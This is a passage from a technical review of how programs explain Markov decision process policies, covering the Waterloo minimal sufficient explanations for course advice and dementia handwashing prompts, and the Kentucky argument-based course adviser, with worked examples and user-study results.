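The program then tried to fill in one of four templates:

- the recommended action is the only one available;
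- it is the only action that leads to the preferred scenario with a probability above 50 per cent;
- it leads there with the highest probability, which the program states;
- it is one of several actions that lead there with a probability above 50 per cent.

Usually several templates fitted, so the program needed an order of preference. If the student had no alternative, the program reported this and stopped. Otherwise it looked first for an action that earned several rewards immediately, then several rewards later, then one reward immediately, and finally one reward later. Khan and colleagues chose this order because they thought students would find it convincing, but they had not yet tested it on anyone.

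In one of their examples, the program recommended CS343 and CS448 to a student who had taken no electives, because this pair had the highest probability, 73.51 per cent, of leading the student to complete six courses and cover all three areas. That figure is 0.95 to the sixth power, so the hand-built model apparently gave the student a 95 per cent chance of passing each course. A designer who knew the real pass rates could have checked this assumption.

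### Adding knowledge that the rewards leave out

The reward function has no penalty for failing a course, so the policy avoids failures only because they make six passes impossible. But any student understands that failing is bad, and an explanation could use this if the program had the information. Khan and colleagues therefore proposed an optional *ontology*, a structured description of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them.

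An expert could list scenarios in the ontology and score each one, using positive scores for desirable scenarios, negative scores for undesirable ones, and larger magnitudes for those that mattered more. The expert could also add rules. One rule in the course adviser checked whether a student had completed the prerequisites for a course, and another removed pairs with missing prerequisites from the comparison. The authors added nine preferred scenarios of their own, one for each area and one for each number of completed courses from one to six.

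With the ontology, the program could tell the same student that CS343 and CS448 offered a 90.25 per cent chance of completing two courses and covering two areas by the end of the term. This outcome is easier to picture than a result three terms away, but the model gave no reward for it, so it played no part in the choice of courses. Khan and colleagues recognised this problem, which also affected the frames in the Mexican power plant assistant. They preferred explanations that used the model's own rewards, and said the added scenarios gave only an intuition about good and bad states.

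The ontology also made it harder to select an explanation, because it raised the number of templates the program could fill for this student from six to more than 450. That number fell to 40 after the student had taken two courses and to 9 after four, because fewer results were still open.

### A good argument for the wrong action

An invented example shows the 2008 method's two faults. Suppose two results are worth 10 each and cannot both happen. Action A leads to each result with probability 0.4, so it is worth 8. Action B leads to the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1, and action C has these probabilities swapped, so B and C are each worth 6.

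A is the best action, but no template about reaching a preferred scenario fits it. B has a better chance of the first result, C has a better chance of the second, and neither of A's probabilities is above 50 per cent. Khan and colleagues knew of such cases and suggested looking at undesirable results as well. That would help here, because A has the lowest chance of ending with neither result, 0.2 against 0.4. They expected this to make the problem rarer but not to eliminate it.

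Meanwhile, a template fits B, which leads to the first result with the highest probability, 50 per cent. The resulting sentence is true, but it gives a student no reason to suspect that another action is better. Khan and colleagues give this problem in their 2009 paper as the reason they needed a new method. An action can have the highest chance of a good result without being optimal, so a program needs some way to tell when it has given enough reasons.

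### How the minimal sufficient explanation works

The 2009 method starts from the fact that the value of a policy is a sum of frequencies multiplied by rewards. In a factored MDP, the program needs only one product, or *term*, for each value of each reward variable:

V = Σ λᵢ · rᵢ

Here rᵢ is one possible value of a reward variable, and λᵢ is the occupancy frequency of the scenario in which the variable has that value. The course model has two reward variables with two values each, so the formula has four terms. It would have 117.4 million if the program used a term for every state.

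An explanation E contains some of these terms and leaves out the rest. To measure how much the chosen terms prove, the program assumes the worst about every term it leaves out. It replaces the reward in that term with the lowest value, mᵢ, that the same reward variable can take:

V(E) = Σ λᵢ · rᵢ (terms in E) + Σ λᵢ · mᵢ (terms left out)

The true value of the recommended action is at least V(E). So if V(E) is higher than the Q-value of every other action, the recommended action must be the best, whatever the values of the omitted terms. Khan and colleagues call such an explanation *sufficient*. It is *minimal* if no sufficient explanation has fewer terms. They wanted sufficiency for designers, who need the whole argument when they look for errors, and minimality for users, who want to read as little as possible.

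A short calculation finds the smallest set. Before the explanation contains anything, every term counts at its worst. Putting term i into the explanation raises V(E) by

gainᵢ = λᵢ · (rᵢ − mᵢ)

The program sorts the terms by gain and adds them one at a time, largest first, until V(E) exceeds the Q-value of the second-best action. This order uses the fewest terms possible.

If the program adds every term, V(E) equals the full value of the recommended action, so a sufficient explanation always exists when one action is strictly best. If two actions tie for best, no set of terms can show that one is better. For an action that is not optimal, even all the terms together add up to less than the best action's value. The program therefore avoids the more serious fault of the 2008 version, because it can never produce a sufficient explanation for B in the example above.

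The program then puts each selected term into one of three templates, all of which give the action, the scenario and its frequency. If the recommended action has the highest frequency by a wide margin, which Khan and colleagues set at twice the next highest, the program adds that this is the only action likely to lead to the scenario and that its frequency is higher than any other action's. If the action has the highest frequency by a smaller margin, the program adds that the frequency is "as high as any other action". If another action has a higher frequency, the program gives the figure without a comparison. The first two templates also have versions for the lowest frequency. The third template always fits, so the program always has something to print, which removes the other fault.

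### One reason or two

In the two-course example from the first section, a student who starts with Basics passes Advanced with frequency 0.72 and Basics with frequency 0.99. The reward is 10 for passing Advanced and 4 for passing Basics, and the lowest value of each reward variable is 0, so the gains are 7.2 and 3.96. Starting with Advanced is worth 6.6. The first gain alone exceeds 6.6, so the program can stop there. Starting with Advanced leads to a pass in Advanced with frequency 0.30, less than half of 0.72, so the strongest template applies. The program would report that Basics is the only course likely to lead to a pass in Advanced about 0.72 times, which is higher than for any other course.

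Now suppose that a student without Basics passes Advanced with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. A student who fails in the first term should now take Advanced in the second, whichever course they failed. Basics is still the best first choice, but by a smaller margin.

| | Chance of 0.3 without Basics | Chance of 0.5 without Basics |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Basics first | 11.16 | 11.3 |
| Value of Advanced first | 6.6 | 9.3 |
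| Term for passing Advanced | 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 | 0.77 × 10 = 7.7 |
| Term for passing Basics | 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 | 0.90 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Terms needed | 1 | 2 |

The first term is larger than before, but 7.7 does not exceed 9.3, so the program has to add the second term. In general, the closer the alternatives are in value, the more terms an explanation needs. Khan and colleagues point out that a long explanation is a sign that some other action would do almost as well.

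### Why adding a constant changes nothing

Adding the same number to every reward does not change the best policy, and Khan and colleagues wanted the explanation to stay the same too. If the explanation changed, a designer might look for an error that did not exist.

This works because of the worst-case rule. Suppose the designer adds 5 to the reward for Advanced whether the student passes or not, so that a pass is worth 15 and anything else is worth 5. With this change to the original example, Basics first is worth 16.16 and Advanced first is worth 11.6. The term for passing Advanced is 0.72 × 15 = 10.8. In the remaining 0.28 of cases the student still gets at least 5, which adds 1.4 and brings V(E) to 12.2. This exceeds 11.6 by 0.6, just as 7.2 exceeded 6.6. If the program had counted the omitted terms as zero, V(E) would have been only 10.8, and the single reason would no longer have been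 enough.

The general proof uses the fact that each reward variable has exactly one value at every step, so the frequencies of its values add up to the number of steps, whatever the policy. Adding a constant c to every value therefore raises V(E) and the value of every policy by the same amount. The gains do not change, because rᵢ and mᵢ both go up by c. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number multiplies both sides of the comparison by that number.

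The worst-case rule also matters when some rewards are negative. A program that ignored omitted terms could leave out a serious penalty and wrongly classify its explanation as sufficient.

### Results from 182 states

Khan and colleagues computed explanations for 182 starting states of the course model. One term was enough in 134 of them, and the other 48 needed two. The second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent of the best in the states that needed one term, and 81 per cent in those that needed two.

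They describe these explanations as short compared with a maximum of four terms, but the real maximum in this model is two. Each reward variable has a high value and a low value. The term for the low value has a gain of zero, because its reward is already the worst possible, so the program never needs it. The explanations for 48 states, about a quarter of the total, therefore contained every term that could be useful.

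The limit of two terms also explains much of the pattern in the averages. If the low rewards are zero, the larger of the two terms makes up at least half of the total value, so one reason is enough whenever the second-best action is worth less than half as much as the best. A student who has already failed an elective can only earn the reward for areas, so one reason is always enough for them. The course model was an easy test of minimality compared with the handwashing model, where no explanation needed more than six of the 19 terms.

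More impressively, the program produced an explanation in about one second on an ordinary laptop of the time, provided that it had already computed the policy and the second-best action. Finding the frequencies takes the most computation, and in the worst case the work grows with the cube of the number of states, which would be infeasible with 117.4 million. The program avoided this by using algebraic decision diagrams, which store a table compactly by grouping together all the states with the same number. Nashed, Goldman and colleagues count the method among those that need little computation and are easy to implement.

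### What "sufficient" means to a reader

The proof in the first version of the two-course example is that 7.2 is greater than 6.6, but the student sees neither number. They see that Basics leads to a pass in Advanced about 0.72 times, more often than any other course does. To check the proof, they would also need the reward for the pass, the lowest possible rewards, the frequencies of the scenarios that the program left out, and the Q-value of every alternative. Those Q-values depend on all the later decisions that made the policy hard to explain.

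Poupart, Khan and Black (2010), in *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, say they deliberately left out the utilities because users find them harder to grasp than frequencies. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the text gives evidence for the recommendation rather than a proof. The student has to trust the program's check that the reasons are sufficient.

In the case with actions A, B and C, the 2009 method can explain A. Each of A's two terms is worth 4 and the alternatives are worth 6, so both terms are necessary, and together they are enough. But for each result, another action has a higher frequency, so both terms go into the template without a comparison. The student would read that A leads to each of the two results about 0.4 times. This meets the definition of a complete explanation but seems unlikely to persuade anyone.

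Explanations with a single reason are better in this respect, because the recommended action always has the highest frequency for the scenario they name. If another action reached that scenario at least as often, it would earn at least as much reward there and could do no worse than the worst case elsewhere. Its Q-value would then be at least V(E), which the stopping rule excludes.

The shortest explanation may not give the most informative reason, because the program sorts terms by their size for the recommended action, not by how much they differ from the alternatives. Poupart and colleagues give an example with two requirements, six electives and all three areas, each worth 100. The best pair of courses meets the electives requirement with frequency 0.67 and the areas requirement with frequency 0.95, for a value of 162. For the second-best pair, the frequencies are 0.25 and 0.68, for a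 value of 93. The areas term for the best pair is worth 95, which is more than 93, so the explanation mentions only the areas, even though the two pairs differ more on electives.

Yet 42 of the 69 points of difference come from the better chance of completing six electives, and 27 from the better chance of covering the areas. An adviser would surely start with the electives, since one choice gives the student a 67 per cent chance of completing them and the other only 25 per cent. A student could also easily read the explanation as describing a tie, because 0.95 is less than twice 0.68 and the program would therefore use the template "as high as any other action".

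The same thing happens in the second version of the two-course example. The program lists passing Advanced as the first reason, although the two choices hardly differ on it (0.77 against 0.75). Nearly all the advantage of starting with Basics comes from the second reason, where the frequencies are 0.90 and 0.45.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues criticise the worst-case assumption because it is stricter than necessary, makes explanations longer and hides the negative reasons from the user. Their method, like other later ones, uses the differences between two actions.

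### What advisers and students thought

Khan and colleagues showed explanations for several states to undergraduate advisers. The advisers thought students with poor results would benefit, because the explanations would draw their attention to requirements they were likely to miss. They expected students who cared a lot about grades to like the explanations too. The advisers also thought they could use the transition probabilities in their own work to check their impressions of which courses were easy or hard.

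The advisers doubted that a program could replace them. An adviser also considers a student's interests and career plans, the difficulty of a course, and common prejudices about areas, courses and professors. Khan and colleagues answered that a richer model could include such preferences, but said that building one was a separate problem from explaining it.

They then recruited 37 undergraduate and graduate computer science students. Each student saw recommendations for five situations, three with explanations written by the program and two with explanations of the kind that human advisers give. For the study, the program's text was a little friendlier than the original templates, with "about 79% chance" in place of "about 0.79 times".

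One explanation that Poupart and colleagues reproduce recommends CS348 and CS370. It gives a 79 per cent chance of completing six electives, as high as for any other pair, and a 74 per cent chance of covering all three areas. These figures could not both be right for the seven electives in the 2008 paper. Any six of those cover all three areas, so the chance of covering the areas must be at least as high as the chance of completing six. CS348 is not among the seven, however, so the study may have used a different list. A designer can make this sort of check from two lines of text but could not make it from the policy alone.

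The 37 students judged three of the program's explanations each, which gives 111 judgements:

- in 65 cases (59 per cent) the student understood the explanation without any other information;
- in 84 (76 per cent) they believed it was accurate;
- in 79 (71 per cent) it gave them extra information that helped them decide;
- in 77 (69 per cent) they wanted information beyond what it contained.

Students who needed more information to understand an explanation mostly wanted the frequencies for other courses or an account of where the probabilities came from. The larger group who wanted further information were mainly dissatisfied with the model. Like the advisers, they wanted it to include students' interests, career plans and the difficulty of the courses. The model left these factors out, so no explanation of it could have supplied them.

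In 26 cases the student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in 9 of those the student changed their mind after seeing the explanation. Most of the others still disagreed because of a factor that the model did not include. The study had no group that saw the recommendations without explanations, so some of the nine might have changed their minds simply by thinking again. The cases were not independent, but even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20 and 54 per cent.

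It is also unclear whether the nine changes of mind are a success, because the study did not measure whether the recommendation was right for those students. Khan is wary of persuasion as a goal. His thesis lists ways a program could exploit people's biases to win acceptance, such as adding irrelevant information or comparing its choice with extreme alternatives. He writes that his own aim was to help people understand whether the model is correct. Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, at the University of Kentucky, did set out to persuade. In *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, they accept that the Waterloo method convinces people who understand probabilistic planning, but they suspect it is less convincing to the average person.

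Khan and colleagues also asked each student to choose between the program's explanations, the advisers' explanations and both together.

| | Both together | Adviser's only | Program's only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Most trustworthy | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Easiest to understand | 32% | 65% | 3% |

Few students would have given up the adviser, and only one of the 37 found the program's explanations on their own the easiest to understand. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the advisers' more personal language and subject-specific terms. The students' preference for having both is fairly weak evidence of the program's value, because most people will take a second opinion if they give up nothing to get it. Their answers about when they would use the program are better evidence. Eighty-nine per cent said they would use it before meeting an adviser, to look at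 the options for themselves, and 70 per cent said they would use it afterwards, to make a final decision. However, these answers describe only what the students intended to do, and as computer science students they were probably more comfortable with probabilities than most people.

### Why this pair and not that one?

Throughout the study, students asked why one action was better than another, especially when they had preferred a different pair of courses. The 2008 version had answered such questions with a simple negated template, for example that the student's choice did not have the highest chance of reaching a preferred scenario. But a choice that is not optimal can still have the highest chance of reaching some preferred scenario, so this answer could not always be used.

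After the study, Khan and colleagues extended the 2009 program to answer these questions. The extended program first finds the minimal sufficient explanation for the recommended action, then fills in the same templates for the action the student prefers and shows the two sets of frequencies side by side. A student who wanted to start with Advanced would see that taking Basics first leads to a pass in Advanced with frequency 0.72, compared with 0.30 for their own choice. Many students had asked for this comparison, and it is much easier to judge than the 0.72 alone.

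The stopping rule ensures that the recommended action comes out ahead on the listed reasons taken together, once the frequencies are weighted by their rewards. The action may still be behind on one of them, and then the student can see what they would give up by choosing it.

However, the program chooses the reasons before the student names an alternative. In Poupart and colleagues' numerical example, a student who asked about the second-best pair would learn that it lowered their chance of covering all three areas from 95 per cent to 68, but not that it lowered their chance of completing six electives from 67 per cent to 25.

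## Handwashing prompts: the same method for a carer

The second model that Khan and colleagues explained came from a device that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. The explanations were for a nurse or other carer, whereas a student using the Waterloo course-advice program both reads the explanation and takes the courses. As before, the program looked for the fewest reward terms that prove an action best, but the model had to change because the device used a POMDP.

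### The device at the sink

People with moderate or severe dementia often need someone to remind them of each step in a routine task. In 2007, Hoey, von Bertoldi and colleagues presented a system that gives some of these reminders, in *Assisting Persons with Dementia during Handwashing*. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel. The system uses their positions to estimate how far the washing has got and how aware the person is of what they are doing. It then does nothing, plays a prompt or calls a carer.

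The model has nine state variables and 25 actions. One variable, the plan step, covers the state of the hands (dirty, soapy or clean, and wet or dry) and whether the water is running. Another covers what the person is doing, such as using the soap or drying their hands. Three more describe the person's overall level of dementia, their awareness of the task and the kind of prompt they respond to. A simple prompt tells the person to use the soap. A more detailed one adds their name and the colour and position of the bottle, and the most detailed includes a video.

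The designers set the rewards by hand. Finishing the task earns a large reward. Each prompt carries a penalty, which is larger for more detailed prompts because they make people feel less independent. Calling a carer carries a large penalty if the person is aware or responsive. The policy therefore balances the chance of clean hands against the harm of interrupting someone who might manage alone.

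Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested the device for eight weeks with six residents of a care home in Toronto. Those with moderate dementia needed 60 per cent fewer interactions with a carer when the device was on. The device's actions were clinically correct 78 per cent of the time. A carer supervising it would therefore see a questionable action more than one time in five, and might want to know why the device chose it.

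Khan and colleagues intended the explanations to help a carer judge whether a prompt was valid and the system was working properly. The person washing their hands is in no position to use an argument about frequencies, which would only give them more to follow. Some users of earlier versions forgot which task they were doing and washed the towel or their face, so many of the prompts remind the person that they are washing their hands.

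A carer may not have much time to read explanations. Mihailidis and colleagues designed the device to work without button presses because they thought it unreasonable to expect overworked carers, let alone people with Alzheimer's disease, to press buttons. Explanations on a screen would probably be more useful for reviewing a session afterwards than for deciding whether to step in.

### Treating every state as visible

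Khan and colleagues turned the POMDP into an MDP by assuming that the system could see every state. They also renamed variables and values, because the program prints these names in its explanations. The original model labels the plan steps with letters, and the last step, k, presumably became "Clean&Dry".

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues describe how to make an earlier version of the model fully observable. The designer has to remove the hidden variable for how responsive the person is and assume that the system detects the hands and the water without error. They considered the second assumption reasonable if the sink had extra cameras and a sensor on the tap. Without the hidden variable, however, the system could no longer adapt to the individual.

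The MDP that Khan and colleagues used has 207,360 states, the same number as the POMDP. They seem to have kept the variables for the person's state of mind and treated them as observable. This is a much stronger assumption than the POMDP makes, because no sensor on a tap can detect whether someone knows what they are doing.

Even the visible part of the task was hard for the system to follow. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) compared the behaviour the system rated most likely with a human rater's judgement from the recordings. Where the rater could name a behaviour, the two agreed in about 65 per cent of cases. In use, the system copes with this by assigning a probability to every possible state and choosing an action that suits the whole distribution, rather than relying on a single guess.

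In one session, a woman turned on the water, rinsed her hands without soap and began to dry them. The system had not clearly detected her use of the tap, and gave roughly equal probabilities to the water being on and off. After 31 seconds it prompted her to use the soap. In the model, soap is a correct next step whether the water is on or off, but a prompt to turn on the water would have been wrong if it was already running. This is a good reason to choose the soap prompt, but an explanation that starts from a known state cannot include it, because the reason depends on uncertainty about the water.

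When it is very uncertain what the person is doing, the best action may be to do nothing and watch. In simulations, Hoey and colleagues compared the POMDP policy with a simpler one that picks the most likely state and then acts as the MDP policy would. The simpler policy prompted more aggressively. It earned more reward than the POMDP policy with simulated users who had severe dementia and no awareness of the task (6.8 against 3.8), but much less with those who had mild dementia and full awareness (3.7 against 8.3). Across all types of user, the POMDP policy did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

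The two policies therefore differ in their actions as well as their reasons. Khan and colleagues' program explains the best action in the MDP, which may be to give a prompt when the real device would have waited. A carer who used these explanations to check the device could read a sound argument for an action the device did not take.

The explanations also leave out the state the program starts from. If the device told someone to use the soap when their hands were already soapy, the carer would surely first ask whether it had failed to detect the soap, and a forecast of later events does not answer that question. During the trial, a technician in the next room could see the system's estimates as bar charts, which would have been more helpful here than the text.

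Khan and colleagues planned to extend the method to POMDPs, and a later system for a reconnaissance robot did explain POMDPs. In his thesis, Khan points out that it is not obvious how to report visits to states that nobody can observe, and that an explanation might also have to describe the system's current estimate of the state.

### Two to six reasons in four seconds

The handwashing MDP has three reward variables. Two have two possible values each and the third has 15, so an explanation could contain up to 19 terms. Khan and colleagues computed explanations for 382 randomly generated starting states.

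| Terms needed | Starting states | Average value of second-best action, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | 51% |
| 3 | 94 | 62% |
| 4 | 119 | 68% |
| 5 | 2 | 61% |
| 6 | 25 | 69% |

As with the courses, explanations tended to be longer when another action was nearly as good. The five-term row is an exception, but it contains only two states.

These results are better evidence than the course model's results that the method keeps explanations short, because at most two terms could be useful in that model. Here 16 terms could be useful, all but the one for each reward variable's lowest value. But some of the 16 probably matter very little in practice, because a good policy seldom uses the prompts with the highest costs, so the terms for those costs have frequencies close to zero.

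Every state needed at least two terms, and 146 of the 382 needed four or more. Four lines of variable names and decimals are a lot to read about a single prompt. Explanations in daily use might differ in length, because the random starting states may not resemble those at a real sink. A carer would mostly ask about surprising prompts, and if these are close decisions, their explanations will be among the longer ones.

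Each explanation took about four seconds to compute, compared with one second for the courses, although the course model has more than 500 times as many states. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler rewards in the course model. The program computes a frequency for every scenario under every action, or 4 × 21 = 84 for the courses and 19 × 25 = 475 for handwashing. The number of steps must also have contributed, because the program computes frequencies one step at a time, and the course model ends after three steps while the handwashing model runs for up to 100. The number of states matters less than one might expect because the program uses decision diagrams.

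### What "about 12.71 times" means

Khan and colleagues print one handwashing explanation in full. The recommended action is to do nothing now, and the program gives two reasons. Doing nothing is likely to lead to clean, dry hands "about 0.71 times", which is higher than for any other action. It is also likely to lead to the scenario "NoPrompt" "about 12.71 times", which is as high as for any other action.

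A reader could easily take the second figure to mean that the device will stay silent on about 13 occasions. But the count is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, all the visits over 100 steps together add up to

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 19.9

If the device never prompted, the frequency of "NoPrompt" would be about 19.9, not 100. The figure of 12.71 is 64 per cent of this maximum, but early steps count for much more than late ones, so the device is not necessarily silent in 64 per cent of the steps.

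The explanation can give almost the same figure for sessions with very different numbers of prompts. In one invented session, the device is silent for 20 steps and then prompts at each of the remaining 80, so the discounted count of silent steps is 12.83. In another, the device is silent for one step, prompts nine times and then stays silent for the last 90 steps, so the count is 12.86.

The carer cannot convert the figure into minutes either, because a step has no fixed length. The original system starts a new step when the person's hand movements change its estimate, or when nothing has changed for a long time.

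The 0.71 is more misleading because it looks like a probability. If the model counts the completed task only once, a person certain to finish after seven steps has a frequency of 0.95⁷, or 0.70. A person with a 75 per cent chance of finishing at the next step, and no chance after that, has a frequency of 0.71. A carer might be happy to leave the first person alone but not the second. The student study could use the friendlier wording "79% chance" because courses have no discounting, but "71% chance" would usually be wrong here.

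Both figures have an exact meaning if one treats the discount as a 5 per cent chance that the process stops after each step. Then 0.71 is the probability that the person finishes before the process stops, and 12.71 is the expected number of silent steps before it stops. But real handwashing does not stop in this way. Khan and colleagues concede that explanations may seem unintuitive when a model uses discounting only to make the computation easier, and that users may need to be told about the discounting. In 2010 Poupart and colleagues still listed explaining the effect of the discount factor as future work.

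### What a carer could use

The comparisons in the sample explanation are easier to use than the numbers. Leaving the person alone gives the highest frequency of clean, dry hands, and no other action leads to more silence. A carer could sum this up as "wait, they will probably manage with little help", and compare it with their own knowledge of the person.

But the carer can read it this way only if they know why silence is good. The program leaves out the rewards, so "NoPrompt" appears as a reason with no mention of independence. The explanation sounds almost circular: the device should not prompt because then there will be fewer prompts. The text also omits that the person is aware of the task, which a carer would probably mention first. The Mexican group's method, which picks out one variable of the present state, might have identified this awareness.

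The comparisons could also help a carer notice an error. If the program followed its rule that "higher than any other action" means at least twice as high, every other action would lead to clean, dry hands no more than about 0.36 times. An experienced carer might well doubt that a single unnecessary prompt could lower the figure that much, and this doubt would be worth reporting to the designer.

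Khan and colleagues report no test with carers, so it is unknown whether carers would read the explanations in this way. Their user study covered only course advice. Boger and colleagues had professional carers evaluate an earlier MDP for handwashing, but those carers judged its prompts, not explanations of them. Khan's 2013 thesis repeats the results for the 382 states, again without a study of carers. In it, he suggests that explanations for people with no knowledge of probability might have to drop the frequencies.

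## Course advice at Kentucky: arguments meant to convince

Thomas Dodson, Nicholas Mattei and Judy Goldsmith at the University of Kentucky had already built a system without frequencies when Khan suggested dropping them. Their program, presented in 2011, recommends a student's next course and gives its reasons in a short paragraph of ordinary English with no numbers. *An english-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes* (Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, 2013), which they wrote with Joshua Guerin, describes a later version.

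The group wanted students to take the advice, because research on shopping software had found that people often ignore a computer's recommendation if they distrust or misunderstand it.

### Explanations and arguments

Dodson and colleagues borrow a distinction from a critical thinking textbook. In an explanation, both sides already accept that a statement is true and discuss why, whereas in an argument, one side tries to convince the other that it is true. The designers of an MDP are sure that the optimal action is a good choice, but a student who has just read the recommendation may not be, so the program has to produce an argument.

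The Waterloo program added reasons until they proved the action best. Dodson and colleagues call this a "most coverage" approach because the reasons must account for enough of the reward. They call their own approach "most convincing" because their program looks for the true statements that will influence an ordinary student most.

Dodson and colleagues had two reasons to think that frequencies would not convince students. The first was that psychologists have shown that people reason badly with probabilities. The second was only the researchers' intuition that the average person dislikes being told that their success has a fixed probability.

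Another reason is that an MDP discounts at a constant rate, but people tend to discount *hyperbolically*, which means they discount a reward steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A student may therefore care little about a benefit four terms away that has a large weight in the model. To address this, Dodson and colleagues describe a long-term plan in terms of its effect on the student's next decision.

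### A minor in computer science

The model covers a minor, a short programme that students take alongside their main subject. Its five required courses are introductory programming, program design, software engineering, discrete mathematics, and algorithms. Calculus II is optional. The state records a grade for each course (good, pass, fail or not taken) and the student's high school average. The student takes one course per step.

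The model has about 2,400 states, far fewer than the Waterloo one. The reward is 4 for a good grade and 2 for a pass, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the policy favors getting high grades as early as possible. The group set up the model by hand and took the transition probabilities from the university's past course records.

Calculus II earns no reward. The designers included it because students who take it tend to do better in discrete mathematics and algorithms, and they wanted to see whether the program could explain a course that is useful only as preparation for later ones. A method that lists rewards can mention such a course only indirectly, through the later grades it improves. The Kentucky method compares courses by how they affect other courses, so it can give the reason directly.

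### How a course changes the value of the next one

The model-based part of the program starts with the value of taking two given actions in a row and then following the policy. In the Kentucky model a reward belongs to a state, so this value is

V₂(s, a₁, a₂) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) · [R(s′) + γ · Σ P(s″ | s′, a₂) · V(s″)]

The outer sum runs over the states s′ that can follow the first action, and the inner sum over the states s″ that can follow the second. The agent takes a₂ whatever the result of a₁.

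The program then compares two sequences that end in the same action but begin differently. One begins with the recommended action π(s) and the other with an alternative b. The difference is the *action-factored differential value*, or AFDV:

Δ(b, a) = V₂(s, π(s), a) − V₂(s, b, a)

When this difference is positive, action a is worth more next time if the agent takes the recommended action now instead of b. The program computes the difference for every alternative b and every next action a, so the work grows with the square of the number of actions. With six courses, there are only 30 differences.

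Finally, for each next action, the program counts the alternatives that would do more for it than the recommended action:

x(a) = number of alternatives b for which Δ(b, a) < 0

It mentions the next actions with the lowest count. A count of 0 means that no alternative leads to a higher value when followed by that action.

In the two-course example, the recommended first course is Basics and the only alternative is Advanced. A student who takes Basics and then Advanced has an expected total of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 3 = 11.1. The best policy has a slightly higher expected total, 11.16, because a student who fails Basics retakes it instead of going on to Advanced. A student who takes Advanced twice passes it with probability 0.51, for an expected total of 5.1.

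| Next course | Value if Basics comes first | Value if Advanced comes first | AFDV | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 11.1 | 5.1 | +6.0 | 0 |
| Basics | 3.96 | 6.6 | −2.64 | 1 |

Advanced has the lower count, so the program's explanation would be that Basics will best prepare the student for Advanced. A good adviser would say the same. For the Mexican group, the relevant variable would instead have been the number of terms left.

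### What "prepare" leaves out

The program's sentence is right here, but "prepare" overstates what the program has calculated. The value of a two-course sequence includes the reward for the first course. Taking Basics before Advanced adds 6.0 to the value, but 3.6 of that is the expected reward for passing Basics, and only 2.4 comes from a better chance of passing Advanced.

The program would print the sentence even if passing Basics did not help students pass Advanced. Suppose every student passes Advanced with probability 0.3, whether or not they have passed Basics. Basics is still the best first course, though only by 6.66 to 6.6. Basics followed by Advanced is worth 6.6, and Advanced taken twice is still worth 5.1. The count for Advanced therefore stays at 0, and the program prints that Basics will best prepare the student for Advanced, although it has no effect on their chances of passing.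 Comparing only the student's chances in the second course would avoid this mistake.

The count also ignores how much better each alternative is. An alternative that is better by 0.01 counts as much as one that is better by 5, so a course can be left out of the explanation because of a difference too small to matter.

A more serious problem is that the method fixes the second action before anyone knows the result of the first. Suppose action A leads with equal probability to one of two states. In each state, one of two next actions earns 10 and the other earns nothing, and the action that earns 10 differs between the states. Action B leads to a state in which either next action earns 6. A is the better choice, because an agent who takes it can see the result, pick the right next action and earn 10. But each fixed sequence that begins with A is worth only 5, so by the program's measure B is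 the better preparation for both next actions.

Dodson and colleagues know that the method can fail to support the best action. The program then gives a standard sentence saying that the action leads to the greatest expected reward, which at least keeps the explanation from contradicting the policy. The researchers call these cases rare and "pathological". Such cases may well be rare among university courses, but a medical test followed by a treatment has this form, since doctors order a test so that the result can decide what they do next.

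They admit two other limits. The method can break down if positive and negative rewards cancel out within two steps, so they claim only that it works in every domain without negative rewards. The handwashing model penalizes prompts, so this claim does not cover it. The method of choosing what to mention also assumes that the recommended action is optimal. For large factored models, software can often find only a good policy, not an optimal one, and the group would have to adapt the method for such cases.

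### What happened to past students

The second part of the program uses records of real students rather than the model's predictions. Its database holds 2,693 grades from six courses, received by 955 students who started at Kentucky between 2001 and 2004. Explanation that refers to similar past decisions or events is called *case-based explanation*.

A case here consists of a grade in one course, the decision to take another course later, and the grade in the later course. A student who got an A in introductory programming and later a B in program design supplies one case. If the same student also took Calculus II after introductory programming, that is another case.

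There are two ways to use such records. Case matching finds one or two past students with nearly the same transcript and shows what happened to them. Case aggregation combines all the relevant cases into statistics. Dodson and colleagues chose aggregation because 955 students are too few for close matches, and some states that the model can reach have hardly any cases or none.

The program first finds how everyone in the database did in the recommended course. It then finds how students did who share one of the present student's grades. If the second group more often received a good grade, the program can use the comparison. Dodson and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for the program design course:

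| Past students | Number | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who took the course | 650 | 46% | 38% | 15% |
| Good grade in introductory programming | 200 | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Good grade in Calculus II | 150 | 67% | 20% | 13% |

A student with good grades in both earlier courses would read, correctly, that either grade makes a good grade in program design more likely. But 15 per cent of students who did well in programming get a poor grade in program design, the same share as among all students, so a student who mainly wants to avoid failing has little reason to feel reassured.

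The comparison also gives students a reason to expect a good grade in program design, but not a reason to choose it over another course. Students who do well in introductory programming probably do better than average in most courses, so the database could supply a similar sentence for many other courses.

These statistics play no direct part in the policy's choice of a course. In his thesis, Khan calls explanations of this kind *reconstructive*, meaning that they start from the system's conclusion and support it with other knowledge. He gives the example of a program that justifies a neural network's answer by showing a similar case from its training data. Such explanations need not reflect how the system reached its answer, though they should not be factually wrong. Some researchers call them white lies. Khan considers them unsuitable for experts looking for errors, who need to see the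 system's actual reasoning.

The Kentucky statistics are closer to the model than that comparison suggests, because both come from the university's records. If past students with good programming grades did well in program design, the model should predict much the same.

### Words in place of probabilities

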